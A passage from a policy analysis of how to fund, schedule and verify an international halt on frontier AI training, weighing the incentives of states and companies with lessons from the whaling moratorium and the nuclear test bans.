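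To cover the whole yearly cost of $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion, a 1% charge would need to apply to $220 billion to $350 billion of revenue. That is probably more than the industry now earns from its models, so governments would have to set a higher rate or add other funding. They would also have to decide how to charge companies that use AI internally or include it free in another product. Basing the charge on computing time used for inference might be simpler than working out revenue, and the monitoring equipment would already record much of the necessary information.

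| Source | What it could raise | Effect of a halt | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions from governments | Whatever they agree to pay | Depends on yearly budgets | Inspectors and the search for hidden chips |
| 0.5% charge on four companies' investment | $3.6 billion a year at the 2026 level | $1.8 billion if investment halves | Research and equipment |
| Charge on chip sales | Depends on production | Nothing while production is stopped | Redesigned chips |
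| Operators pay for monitoring | The cost at each site | Continues while sites operate | Taps and guards |
| 1% charge on inference revenue | $1 billion per $100 billion earned | Likely to continue | Inspectors |

The best arrangement would probably be for operator fees to pay for equipment and guards, government money to pay for intelligence work, and a charge on inference to cover the rest. This would be more complicated than relying on one large contribution, but a single budget dispute would be less likely to stop the whole project.

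### Keeping the money after the first year

In the first year, the frightening events that led governments to halt training would be fresh, and officials would want to be seen acting. If nothing alarming happened in the second year, the halt would look successful and finishing the verification tools would seem less urgent. Companies could also conclude that governments had exaggerated the danger. Either reaction would make the funding harder to renew.

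A halt would also weaken some of the companies that are supposed to pay. A company that depends on investors who expect much better models could lose much of its value once it is barred from training them. The four large technology companies are safer contributors because they also earn money from advertising, shopping and cloud services. A fund that relied on the specialized AI companies could run short even if the industry as a whole remained rich.

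A halt would give frontier companies their strongest reason yet to pay for verification, since they could not train new models until it worked. It would also free some of their engineers and computing equipment. If 10,000 people had been working on frontier training and only 1% of them moved to verification, the verification field would triple from 50 people to 150. Not all of them would have the right skills, because many frontier researchers work mainly on models and data, while Cankaya's list of needed specialists includes many people who design network hardware, optical components and secure electronics. The researchers would be more useful for repeating computations and looking for disguised training.

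Commercial customers might also fund some of the work. Cankaya thinks companies could sell verification to customers who want proof that they are getting the model they paid for. Buyers already have some reason to check, because a provider could secretly substitute a cheaper model. But IFP argues that most verification technology is too far from a commercial product for industry to develop it without help. Both could be right about different tools. Proof that a company used a particular model has an obvious customer, but only governments are likely to buy a device that reveals secret training in a rival country's data center.

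The safest way to protect the funding would be to collect most of it before the halt. A one-time charge of 2% on the $725 billion planned for 2026 would raise $14.5 billion, roughly the middle of the five-year estimate. IFP has proposed a fund in which data-center developers would pool money for power lines and other electrical equipment. It cites an estimate that such a fund, backed only by the largest cloud companies, could mobilize $15 billion to $25 billion over five years. Those companies would be less willing to give the same amount for inspectors, because they benefit directly from investment in their electricity supply. Still, the comparison suggests that they could afford a fund of the necessary size.

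Collecting money in advance would be politically difficult because governments would have to impose the charge while they were still unsure that they wanted a halt. They could compromise by passing a law that set the rates and named the recipient, with the charge taking effect only on the day a halt was announced. Until then, research would still depend on ordinary budgets.

### How inspections can outgrow their budget

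The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a permanent inspectorate that checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It covers more than 180 countries, and in the early 2020s its regular budget was roughly €150 million a year. An AI inspectorate covering 100 sites in two countries for $1 billion a year would cost about six times as much.

The IAEA's member states largely limited its budget growth to inflation from the mid-1980s until 2003, when they approved a substantial increase in the safeguards budget. Inspectors' duties kept expanding during those years, as they took on work in South Africa and several former Soviet republics in the 1990s. After inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear program, governments created the Additional Protocol in 1997, which gave the IAEA wider rights to look for undeclared activities.

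Voluntary contributions have helped fill such gaps. When the Iran nuclear deal gave the IAEA more to monitor, the extra work cost about €9 million a year, and the agency relied on voluntary contributions for part of it. Such funding lets inspectors start quickly but leaves them dependent on whichever governments care most about a particular case.

If an inspectorate's work grew by only 5% a year while its real budget stayed flat, it would have 39% less money for each task after ten years. An AI inspectorate's work could grow much faster, because as training became more efficient, inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters, and far more of them.

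A fixed fee per chip would therefore be a poor basis for the inspectors' budget. In the earlier example where factories made no AI chips, the stock fell to 41% of its original size in four years. Revenue from the fee would fall by the same proportion while small clusters became harder to find. The parties could instead agree on a minimum number of inspections for each kind of site and recalculate the budget each year from the cost of doing them. If a government refused to pay its share, the others would at least know which inspections had to stop.

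### Whether the payers could control the result

People may object that whoever pays for verification will influence what it finds. A company could support tests that its data centers already pass, or withdraw its money from a project that exposed an embarrassing weakness. A government could do the same, and could also favor equipment made by its own companies. The danger is greater if one payer provides most of the money, because engineers know their jobs depend on keeping that payer satisfied.

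In IFP's consortium, frontier AI companies would help define what the verification tools should be able to check, although inspectors would later use those tools on the same companies. Involving them makes sense because they understand the hardware and can provide access to it, but they should not have the final say over which violations matter or when the tools are good enough.

IFP also acknowledges that American government involvement might reduce other countries' trust in the technology. It would ideally like several governments to take part in the research or at least be able to observe it, but it thinks starting quickly probably matters more than securing international support. This is a sensible priority for early prototypes, which engineers will replace anyway. It is riskier for the final design, because Chinese officials who had no part in choosing it could reasonably demand years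 of their own testing.

The technical design can limit how much a payer influences the readings. In Cankaya's system, each side relies on its own equipment, so an American company could pay for the tap on its own data center without gaining control over China's copy of the evidence. The design does much less to limit influence through the budget, because whoever controls the budget can still decide how many sites get taps, how often inspectors visit and whether anyone looks for a particular kind of cheating.

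A compulsory charge gives companies less influence than voluntary grants, because they cannot threaten to stop paying when they dislike a result. The people who attack the tools should have a separate budget from those who build them. The red team at Lucid Computing's testbed has something close to this independence. According to Amodo, it has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones. A payer could still refuse to fund the next round of tests, but it would find it harder to hide the results of the last one.

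The schedule is the part of the work that payers could most easily affect. A government or company that wanted to delay verification could approve the budget late or insist on another study before buying equipment, without falsifying any measurement. The agreement could reduce this risk by releasing money automatically when engineers reach set milestones, and by letting other contributors cover a missing payment without renegotiating the whole budget.

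## Who gains from finishing early or late

Finishing the verification tools ends the halt, so anyone who prefers the halt has a reason to delay the work, and anyone who wants to train models has a reason to declare it done. A government that pays its share late may be short of money, or it may not want the tools finished.

Slow-walking, or disguised delay, is hard to prove. A team that asks for six more months to speed up the wiping of a server's disks may be sincere, but a team that wanted to stall could ask for the same thing. The opposite of slow-walking is premature certification, or declaring the regime ready when the tests don't justify it.

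A team's objections are more revealing when tracked over time. An honest team names a defect and a test that would settle the matter, and stops objecting once the equipment passes, while a stalling team finds a new objection as soon as engineers answer the last one. Signs of premature certification include raising the limit on unexplained alarms after seeing the results and dropping a hard test.

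### What each party wants

The leading state, currently the United States, would usually want to finish early, because its lead is worth most if training resumes soon and a long halt gives its rival time to build a chip industry. A newsletter post by mtslive, in *America First*, claims that only one country can produce a frontier model. If that is true, American companies could expect to be first again when training resumes.

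But a government that expects its lead to become permanent may not want working checks. An article in War on the Rocks argues that such a government would have no incentive to join even a system in which each country warns the other of large training runs. The government might prefer training to resume under weak checks. Its companies would have built many of the tools, so it could rush certification while delaying the inspections that expose its own laboratories.

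A late finish helps the trailing state by keeping the leader from pulling further ahead. An essay in Lawfare warns that the country in second place could be annihilated in a war against an opponent whose AI gives it unassailable military dominance. But whether the trailing state prefers a late finish depends on the rules for the restart. Under Plan A, both countries could train up to the same ceiling, so the trailing state could catch up legally and might want an early finish. If the rules limited only the size of each training run, the leader could do many more runs than the trailing state, which would then have more reason to stall.

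China could stall by refusing visits or insisting on testing every instrument itself. It could also speed up the work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Chinese regulators already require AI models to be registered and tested, and argues that China and the United States would both benefit from sharing advances in testing.

Most AI developers want an early finish so they can sell better models. The company with the best model on the day the halt begins may be an exception, since no competitor can legally overtake it until training resumes. Developers can slow the verification work by citing trade secrets to withhold access to their logs, code and engineers. They can also rush it by offering only their easiest sites for tests.

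Chipmakers would gain from an early finish because their sales of training chips would recover. They could also gain from a late one if governments ordered owners to replace old chips with governable ones in the meantime. Chipmakers control the design schedule, and outsiders can't easily check their claims that a feature is infeasible. For example, the industry publicly expressed doubts about location tracking that Nvidia reportedly contradicted in private.

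The verification body's staff would probably keep their jobs after a restart, because permitted training needs more inspection than a ban. They will still tend to ask for one more test, mainly because they would be blamed for certifying a regime that fails, while few people would notice a year of needless testing. If the agreement abolished their agency on completion, they would have a worse motive for delay, because finishing would end their jobs.

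Groups that want a permanent halt gain if the verification work never finishes. They control no equipment, but they can lobby, go to court and publicize every flaw, including real ones. Their incentive changes if finishing the tools doesn't end the halt. In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, better monitoring would strengthen the ban without ending it, so a supporter of a long halt would want the tools finished. But under such a treaty, companies and governments eager to train new models would have less reason to help.

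### When effort is worthwhile

A party helps to finish the work if

gain from resumption × increase in the chance of finishing > cost of the effort

The gain is measured against a continued halt, and the increase is the difference that the party's own effort makes.

Even when both states want to resume, one may leave the joint research to the other. For example, the leader might value resumption at 100 units and the trailing state at 40, with either giving up 5 units to contribute. A lone contribution that raises the chance of finishing by 20 percentage points is worth 20 units to the leader and 8 to the trailing state, so either would contribute if the other did not. But if the leader is already contributing and a second contribution adds only 10 points, it is worth 4 units to the trailing state, less than the 5 it would give up, so the trailing state will not contribute.

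Only the trailing state can open its data centers. If its refusal would lower the chance of success by 60 percentage points, allowing access is worth 24 to that state. Willing states are therefore more likely to fall short on shared research and funding than on inspections, so the agreement should assign each state its own share of the research.

Two willing states may also certify too early. Suppose resumption is worth 100 if the checks work and −100 if they are faulty and a rival cheats, while waiting a year for conclusive tests is worth 80. A state should certify now only if it is more than 90% sure the checks work. If company losses reduce the value of waiting to 50, the threshold falls to 75%. A state that expects to exploit faulty checks itself, and so values that outcome at 50 instead of −100, would certify if it were more than 60% sure, even when waiting is worth 80.

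In the second case, the trailing state prefers the halt. Suppose it values a continued halt at 0, a verified restart at −20, and a collapse followed by unrestricted racing at −100. If the halt has a 10% chance of collapsing without finished tools, not finishing them has an expected value of −10, which is better than −20, so the state stalls. At a 40% chance, the expected value is −40, and the state wants the tools finished. It prefers stalling only when the chance of collapse is below 20%.

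This state would therefore stall until the halt looked fragile, then start helping. By then, engineers might need more years to build the verification than the controls could last. The leader could try to get that help sooner by threatening to leave, but such a threat can itself start the halt's collapse.

### The veto under unanimous certification

If every party has to certify that the verification regime is ready, training can't resume until the party that wants the longest halt agrees. Suppose four parties would sign in the third, third, fourth and ninth years. The halt then lasts until the ninth year, if the controls hold that long. The last party can also demand concessions in return for its signature, such as an end to export controls unrelated to the verification tools.

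A serious argument for unanimity is that no test removes all doubt, and how much doubt to accept is a political choice, as it was in the test-ban talks of 1958–63. Both superpowers also have a veto in practice, because one that rejected the evidence would probably leave the agreement rather than accept an adverse vote. But a state that leaves must do so openly and risk sanctions, whereas under unanimity it can get the same delay by withholding its signature and asking for another study.

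Scher and colleagues want only a few governments to have the power to modify their treaty, so that it stays flexible. That would keep smaller states from blocking a restart. But if changes needed the consent of both the United States and China, either could still stall one.

### How the whaling moratorium became permanent

Governments have tried a conditional halt before. In 1982 the member governments of the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 convention, voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The Commission's *The 'moratorium'* explains that scientists lacked the information to set limits under the old method, and that governments also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable. Under the new rule, a comprehensive assessment was due "by 1990 at the latest", after which governments would consider other limits.

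The UK Government's policy paper *The International Whaling Commission* says the Commission had too little data to assess the effects of the whaling ban, although it did some work on the state of whale stocks. The rule only required governments to consider new catch limits, so the limits stayed at zero when the deadline passed.

The scientists did finish their part, after more than eight years of work on the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating safe catches that allows for large errors in the data. The Commission accepted a draft in 1992. A year later the scientists unanimously recommended the completed version, but the Commission did not adopt it. Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned in protest at governments' disregard for its work. His letter appears in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013).

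Governments adopted the procedure in 1994, but the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) barred its use until the rules included a complete management scheme with inspection. That summer, *Whales for missiles* (1994), an article in the animal advocates' newspaper Animal People, said the ban might end in less than a year.

The negotiators then spent 12 years on the scheme. They disagreed about how many vessels needed international observers, how to track the vessels, whether to keep DNA records of every whale killed, and who would pay. Countries that wanted to hunt helped build the scheme. Japan drafted a chapter on inspection, according to the International Whaling Commission (2000). Norway developed an automatic monitor, the "blue box", with a satellite positioning unit and sensors that detect when the crew fires a harpoon or hauls in a whale. It cost less than £8,500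 per vessel.

In 2004 the chairman of the International Whaling Commission proposed a package deal. The whaling ban would lapse on a specific day, and for an initial period, such as five years, countries could hunt only in their own waters. Delegates objected to every part and agreed to draft more options instead of seeking compromises. The Commission's *Report of the Revised Management Scheme Working Group* (2005) lists five options for inspection, four for sharing costs and five for linking the management scheme to the ban.

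Japan put its own version, which would have lifted the ban, to a vote in June 2005. It needed three-quarters of the votes, but 23 countries voted for it and 29 against. Governments then passed a resolution to hold more meetings, and a year later the working group reported an impasse. Taipei Times (2010) reported that another compromise, which would have allowed whaling under quotas that fell over ten years, had failed.

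The ban on commercial whaling is still in force. Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that a proposal that could have led towards commercial whaling was withdrawn on the last day of the Commission's meeting in Hobart, Australia, this autumn. Some countries hunt anyway. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, Iceland in 2006 and Japan in 2019, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). Norway had formally objected to the ban, as the convention allows, and Japan left the Commission.

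### Obstruction or justified caution

Morishita, who worked at a Japanese national fisheries institute, thinks opponents of whaling deliberately kept the negotiations from finishing. He counts more than 40 meetings in over ten years, and says whenever the whaling side accepted a condition, its opponents proposed another. He adds that campaign groups gain when the conflict continues because it brings them donations and publicity.

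Morishita is far from neutral, but British policy supports part of his account. The UK Government opposed all whaling except limited subsistence hunts by indigenous communities. It also wanted no catch limits until every member had accepted a complete scheme "without objection", a rule that would have let any one country block whaling. Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission* confirms that the UK still opposes commercial whaling on principle.

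Other countries also had good reason to insist on independent observers, because in the 1990s Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had killed more than 100,000 whales without reporting them. The UK Government pointed out that whaling countries already accepted strict monitoring under modern fisheries agreements. Whaling countries also resisted binding limits on scientific whaling, in which a government issues its own permits to kill whales for research. Strict inspection of the commercial catch would have achieved less if a country could kill more whales under those permits.

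In *Dealing in Whales*, the marine scientist Sidney Holt blames politics more generally, saying the catch procedure went unused because governments couldn't agree on how to ensure compliance. The Animal Welfare Institute's *2005*, a campaign group's account of that year's meeting, reports that whaling countries complained of deliberate stalling, while the campaigners suspected the whaling side of holding up a session until its allies arrived.

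Both readings are partly right, because only some of the demands were relevant to enforcing the catch limits. Observers and DNA records could show whether a country had exceeded its quota. But when Norway presented its blue box, several delegations objected that it couldn't record how long whales took to die. That is a reasonable concern about cruelty, but counting the catch doesn't require that information. Governments hadn't agreed in advance what the scheme needed to detect, so nobody could show that a new demand was excessive. Writing a definition of readiness before an AI halt would remove much of this ambiguity.

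### Limits of the comparison

Most governments that blocked a return to whaling lost nothing by it, as Morishita points out. In an AI moratorium, both leading states would give up something their companies and armed forces want, so they should be more eager than Britain or Australia was to finish the work needed to end the moratorium.

The whaling ban could also survive defections, because other countries didn't have to start hunting when Norway killed a few hundred whales. An AI halt would probably end if one superpower resumed frontier training. The whaling ban also became easier to keep as demand fell. WAMC reports that Japanese consumption of whale meat dropped from about 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s to roughly 5,000. Demand for better AI is unlikely to fade, and training keeps getting cheaper. An AI halt that ran past its planned end would therefore be more likely to collapse than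 to last 40 years.

Groups and governments that think superintelligence should never be built most closely resemble Britain on whaling. They would be judging the monitoring of an activity they want to prevent altogether.

### Remedies and the incentives they create

Published milestones would make slow-walking easier to see. The agreement could name who must deliver each instrument, by when, and which test it must pass. Parties could add a requirement later only if they demonstrated a specific way to cheat that the existing checks would miss. The whaling talks had no such rule, so the list of options kept growing. But teams would then work on whatever the milestones measured, and a team close to a deadline would have a reason to keep quiet about a fault. Rewarding anyone who reports a fault would help.

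Independent certification would take the decision away from the governments with the most at stake. Suppose nine experts vote on a regime that works, and each has an 80% chance of recognizing this. They would approve it unanimously only 13% of the time, but at least six would approve it 91% of the time. If the regime were faulty and each expert had a 30% chance of approving it, at least six would do so only 2.5% of the time. These figures assume that the experts judge independently, which they wouldn't if they followed their governments' instructions.

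The new incentive is to influence who votes. In whaling votes, a three-quarters threshold made allies valuable to both sides. A press release from the campaign group OceanCare, *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*, reports that Antigua and Barbuda's commissioner, asked about a possible trade of favors with Japan, cited more than $200 million in Japanese support over two decades and asked, "Is that wrong?" This doesn't prove that Japan bought votes, but it shows why an AI panel should be small, with members whose terms no single government can end.

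Hammond's resignation shows the weakness of a panel that can only advise. If the panel's decisions were binding, a superpower that lost the vote might leave. As a compromise, the panel's approval could take effect after 60 days unless a government published a specific objection, which would trigger one retest. A government that wanted to stall would have to do so publicly, and could do it only once for each defect.

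An expiry date on the moratorium puts pressure on parties that delay verification because they prefer the halt. But it rewards parties that want to resume training without verification, since they can neglect the verification tools and wait for the moratorium to end. Permits to train could expire instead. In the whaling talks, Britain proposed quotas that would last three years and then revert to zero. Expiring permits would reverse the incentive, because parties that prefer the halt would only have to block renewal.

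The agreement would be better if missing the deadline led to an outcome neither side finds attractive. If the verification tools were late, it could allow a few small training runs with foreign inspectors permanently on site. Choussat and Khoja think governments could supervise such runs without new technology. A state that wanted either unrestricted training or none at all would then gain little by delaying the tools, though a state that liked the small runs would still have a reason to delay them.

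Staged resumption makes each decision less frightening, because a mistake at the first stage affects only a small amount of training. But it can also leave the verification work unfinished, because the leading state has less to gain from completing it after each stage. Suppose that state expects 100 units of benefit from full resumption, and the first stage gives it 60. A contribution that requires the state to give up 5 units and raises the chance of completion by 10 percentage points is worth 10 units before that stage. Afterwards it is worth only 4, so the state no longer gains by making it. Companies with the first licenses might also try to keep competitors waiting. The early stages should therefore be small enough that most of the benefit still depends on finishing.

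Penalties would make stalling less attractive. In the second case above, finishing left the trailing state 10 units worse off when the chance of collapse was 10%. If stalling cut the chance of finishing by 50 percentage points, it would gain the state 5 units. If the other parties could prove stalling only a quarter of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 20 units to deter it, which is as much as the state would lose from the restart. Penalties should therefore apply mainly to duties that anyone can check, such as opening a site on an agreed date. If they also applied to technical delays, engineers would hide defects to avoid them. Penalties also give each state a reason to make its rival miss a deadline, for example by withholding data and complaining that the rival's work is late.

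Governments could instead offer a reluctant party a benefit for finishing. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2007) recorded ideas for ending the whaling dispute, including that conservation countries offer whaling countries incentives large enough to win their agreement. In the AI example, a benefit worth more than 10 units, delivered only on completion, would make the trailing state want to finish. It might be a guarantee of equal training limits or access to more chips. The trailing state would then gain by exaggerating its reluctance, so the parties should agree on the benefit before the halt begins, while that state still has to bargain for the halt itself.

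## Whether the work finishes in time

The moratorium can end as planned only if the verification system is finished while the moratorium still holds. Besides the engineering, the parties have to agree on the rules that the checks will enforce, let both sides' security experts attack the equipment, and train inspectors. An engineer who promises verification in two years may mean only a working prototype.

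### The order of the work

Some of this work can overlap. While diplomats negotiate the rules, engineers can start prototyping network taps and isolated clusters for repeating computations, which almost any agreement would need. Governments can train inspectors while factories make the equipment.

Other steps have to wait. Security reviewers need a prototype to attack, and they can't judge its error rate until the parties have agreed on what rate is acceptable. Factories shouldn't start large orders until the review is over, because a hardware flaw could mean replacing every unit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, recommends much the same sequence: pilot programs, then attacks by world-class security teams, then manufacture. Top security teams and manufacturers have little time to spare, so they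 should see only designs that have survived the earlier stages.

The table gives an illustrative schedule in months. All the durations are assumptions, and installation covers only the first few sites licensed for training.

| Step | Has to wait for | Favorable | Middling | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed rules and test standards | Nothing | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| Prototypes and pilots | Nothing | 6 | 12 | 24 |
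| Security review by both sides | Rules and prototypes | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Manufacture | Review | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Installation | Manufacture | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Inspector training | Rules | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Trial operation | Installation and trained inspectors | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Longest chain | | 24 | 48 | 102 |

The longest chain of steps starts with the rules or the prototypes, whichever take longer, and continues through review, manufacture and installation to trial operation. It takes two years in the favorable case, four in the middle case and eight and a half in the unfavorable one. Without overlap, the same steps would take three, six and twelve years. Inspector training is never on the longest chain, so speeding it up would not make verification ready sooner.

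The security review is probably the hardest step to schedule, because after each serious flaw is found, the engineers have to redesign and the reviewers have to start over. Baker and colleagues give examples of flaws in commercial products. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel has also reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in certain security features of Intel and AMD chips. Network taps can be much simpler than those products, but they would face attacks from governments.

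How long manufacturing takes depends on how many devices the parties want. Baker and colleagues think that precise checks might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions. If factories can make 50,000 devices a month, producing one for every chip at five licensed sites of 100,000 chips each would take ten months. Producing one for each of the world's 20 million or so AI chips would take more than 33 years. One device per rack of 72 chips would reduce the worldwide total to about 280,000, or less than six months of production, but the readings would be less precise. This is another reason to reserve the densest monitoring for the few sites licensed to train models.

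### What the published estimates cover

The shortest published estimates are for technology alone. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to get ready, not counting the time to install or audit it.

Harack and colleagues give a similarly short estimate for devices attached outside the AI chips, for example in the network equipment. They think engineers might design, build and deploy these in as little as several months of focused effort. But they say many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of using such devices at scale.

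They estimate that a working regime would take longer. They expect that states could verify rules on data-center computing "within a few years" if the key governments were serious. Their summary of what is verifiable lists such rules as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, which would have to include policy work as well as engineering. New features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute.

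In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate how long each mechanism would take to design and implement. A registry of chip owners and locations would take less than a year. Adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips would take one to three years. Making new chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time for those chips to replace most of the old stock. Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the numbers.

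| Source | Estimate | What would be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, on Plan A | 1–2 years | Monitoring technology |
| Harack and colleagues | Several months | Devices outside the chips |
| Harack and colleagues | A few years, with five assumed in their summary | Working checks on data-center computing |
| Scher and Thiergart | 1–3 years | Secure processors added to existing chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | 2–5 years | New secure chips, in widespread use |
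| Baker and colleagues | An order of work, without dates | Six separate layers of checks |

These estimates mostly measure engineering time under strong political support, so a planner has to add the time that rivals need to agree on rules. A shortage of experts could also slow the work. When Scher and Thiergart rate a mechanism's feasibility as "medium", they mean that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve the necessary innovation in a year. The field now has barely 50 people. If a project needed 200 person-years of work, 50 people working on nothing else would take four years to finish it.

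The middle case of four years therefore falls within the range Harack and colleagues give for a working regime. The favorable case of two years requires nearly everything to go well, including the politics.

### What happened with nuclear testing

The first halt to nuclear tests ended before governments had agreed on how to verify it. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and agreed in less than two months on a design for a system of about 180 monitoring posts. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn while their diplomats negotiated a treaty. Within months, American scientists reported that new data from underground explosions suggested weak tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had believed. The diplomats then argued for years about how many inspections to allow, who would staff the posts and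 who could block a decision.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, with a day or two of notice. The halt had lasted about 34 months, and nobody had built the monitoring network designed in Geneva. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests in a little over two months, a series that must have taken a long time to prepare. The United States resumed testing within weeks of the Soviet Union.

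The scientists had agreed quickly on a design, but the governments still had not settled the rules after nearly three years. An AI halt could face the same delay, so the unfavorable schedule allows 36 months for rules. The comparison is slightly unfair to an AI halt, because the 1958 halt had no inspectors or jointly monitored sites to keep it in place. Even so, the 1958 halt ended for political reasons in less time than a working AI regime would take to build under most of the estimates above.

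By early 1963, the United States had reduced its demand for on-site inspections from as many as 20 a year to seven. According to War on the Rocks, Khrushchev had offered three, though the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. Seismologists could not have settled the difference, because each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. Inspectors could also use their visits to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

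Governments did not sign a comprehensive nuclear test ban until 1996, and its monitoring network is still unfinished. The treaty calls for 321 stations, which detect explosions or sample the air for radioactive traces, and 16 laboratories. After 30 years, the organization preparing for the treaty has certified roughly 90% of these 337 facilities. It certified its first station in China in late 2016, about 20 years after China signed. The network has cost about $1 billion, and the organization's budget is around $130 million a year, though some member states pay late.

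The network became useful long before it was complete. It detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. The first, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton and took place when many stations were still missing. But the treaty has never entered into force, because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Until it enters into force, no country can use it to demand an on-site inspection to investigate a suspicious signal.

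Thirty years would be a very pessimistic forecast for an AI verification regime. The treaty's engineers had to put stations in about 90 countries, some on remote islands, and governments had no deadline. The first restart of AI training would need only a few equipped sites in two countries. But even with nearly all its equipment finished, an AI regime would not be ready, by the definition used here, if inspectors had no legal right to follow up an alarm.

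### How delays add up

Suppose the longest chain has five steps, each with an 80% chance of finishing on time. If the delays are independent, all five are on time in only about 33% of cases:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

For the whole project to have an 80% chance of finishing on time, each step would need about a 96% chance. Few engineering teams could honestly promise that, and diplomats can't promise odds close to it.

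Running steps in parallel creates another problem, because the security review can't start until both the rules and the prototypes are ready. If each independently has an even chance of being ready within 12 months, the chance that both will be is only one in four. Running them in parallel is still much faster than doing one after the other, but the review is less likely to start on time than either step is to finish on time.

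Real delays would tend to occur together, because a government that argues over the rules will probably also delay site visits, while one that wants to finish will help with both. This raises the chance that everything is on time above 33%, but it also makes very long delays more likely. A late step may also not delay the finish if it is off the longest chain of steps, as when inspector training overruns by a few months while factories are still making taps.

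The average delay need not be disastrous. In the middle schedule, if each step of the longest chain had a 20% chance of taking twice as long as planned, the four-year project would finish nearly ten months late on average. The parties should plan for almost five years when they decide how many chips they must find at the start of the halt.

### Build time compared with holding time

The earlier calculation for a joint halt with a good initial search gave a holding time of about two and a half to seven years. Its middle estimate was three and a half years, assuming 10,000 hidden chips and training that becomes three times as efficient each year. The table shows how early or late the regime would be ready for each combination of build time and holding time.

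| Build time | Unfavorable hold: 2.5 years | Middling hold: 3.5 years | Favorable hold: 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable: 2 years | 6 months early | 18 months early | 5 years early |
| Middling: 4 years | 18 months late | 6 months late | 3 years early |
| Unfavorable: 8.5 years | 6 years late | 5 years late | 18 months late |

The verification regime is ready in time in four of the nine combinations. The combinations aren't equally likely, so the chance of finishing in time isn't necessarily 44%. A government that can't find its rival's hidden chips probably also distrusts its rival's equipment, which would both lengthen the time needed to build the regime and shorten the time the moratorium lasts.

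With the middle estimates, the work finishes six months late, and either estimate could be off by much more than that. If the parties began a halt without preparation, they would probably have no better than an even chance of finishing in time, and the average delays calculated above would lower that chance. Several hundred thousand hidden chips could cut the holding time to less than a year, and then even the favorable schedule would be too slow.

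The parties can lengthen the holding time or shorten the build. In the middle case, restricting research enough to cut yearly efficiency gains from threefold to 1.5-fold would add three and a half years to the holding time. No plausible improvement in manufacturing would save that much time. But nobody knows whether governments could enforce such a restriction, whereas they can shorten the build by starting early.

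### Starting before the halt

Preparation helps only if it shortens the longest chain. In the middling case, if engineers finished the prototypes before the halt but the parties had not begun on the rules, the build would still take four years, because the security review would have to wait a year for the rules. If the rules were ready too, the build would take three years. If the two sides had also completed a joint review, it would take two, which is short enough for all three holding times in the table. In the unfavorable case, the same preparation would cut the build from eight and a half years to three and a half, which is well within the favorable holding time but leaves no margin in the middling one.

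The rules and the joint review therefore deserve at least as much early attention as the prototypes. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Neither step would commit anyone to a halt. Officials could use the dialogue to draft test standards and agree on how to examine each other's devices, though any figures would be provisional until their leaders accepted them.

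Scher and Thiergart list six kinds of work that governments should begin early, because they could not finish them quickly in a crisis:

- secure processors that can check or limit what a chip does;
- a data center that both sides trust to examine confidential computations;
- tracking and concentrating the existing chips;
- tracking and concentrating the chip supply chain;
- inference-only chips;
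- protecting model weights against theft.

The shared data center may be the largest of these projects. It might need a new building in a neutral country, and the parties would have to convince themselves that none of the many companies that help make its chips had hidden a weakness in them. Scher and Thiergart think this could take years of collaboration. Cankaya's isolated cluster is meant to avoid this problem.

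Scher and Thiergart expect developing and testing inference-only chips to take at least two years, and probably longer, before mass production begins. Replacing existing chips would then take more years. A restart plan that depends on these chips is therefore unlikely to meet even the middle schedule unless the design work starts well before the halt.

Delay is most harmful in protecting model weights, because later work can't reverse a leak. To monitor how a dangerous model is used, inspectors have to know where every copy is running. Once a thief has taken the weights, anyone with enough chips can run a copy in secret. Scher and Thiergart cite work suggesting that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve.

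Tracking chips is much easier to start, and it would both extend the time a halt could hold and shorten the time needed to build verification. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or infrastructure support for small owners that place their chips in large data centers. They also advise governments to keep AI data centers out of sensitive military facilities, where inspections would be much harder to arrange. These measures would be useful for ordinary regulation even without a halt. In November 2024, they wanted governments to follow H100 resales closely throughout 2025. Smuggling on the scale Epoch AI estimates has already made the initial search for chips harder.

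### Whether AI could speed up the work

AI models that exist when the halt begins could keep running and do some of the engineering. They could write control software, look for security flaws and test the taps against simulated attacks. Baker and colleagues also think AI could reduce the cost of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit meets its specification. The method currently takes so much skilled labor that engineers struggle to apply it to complex systems.

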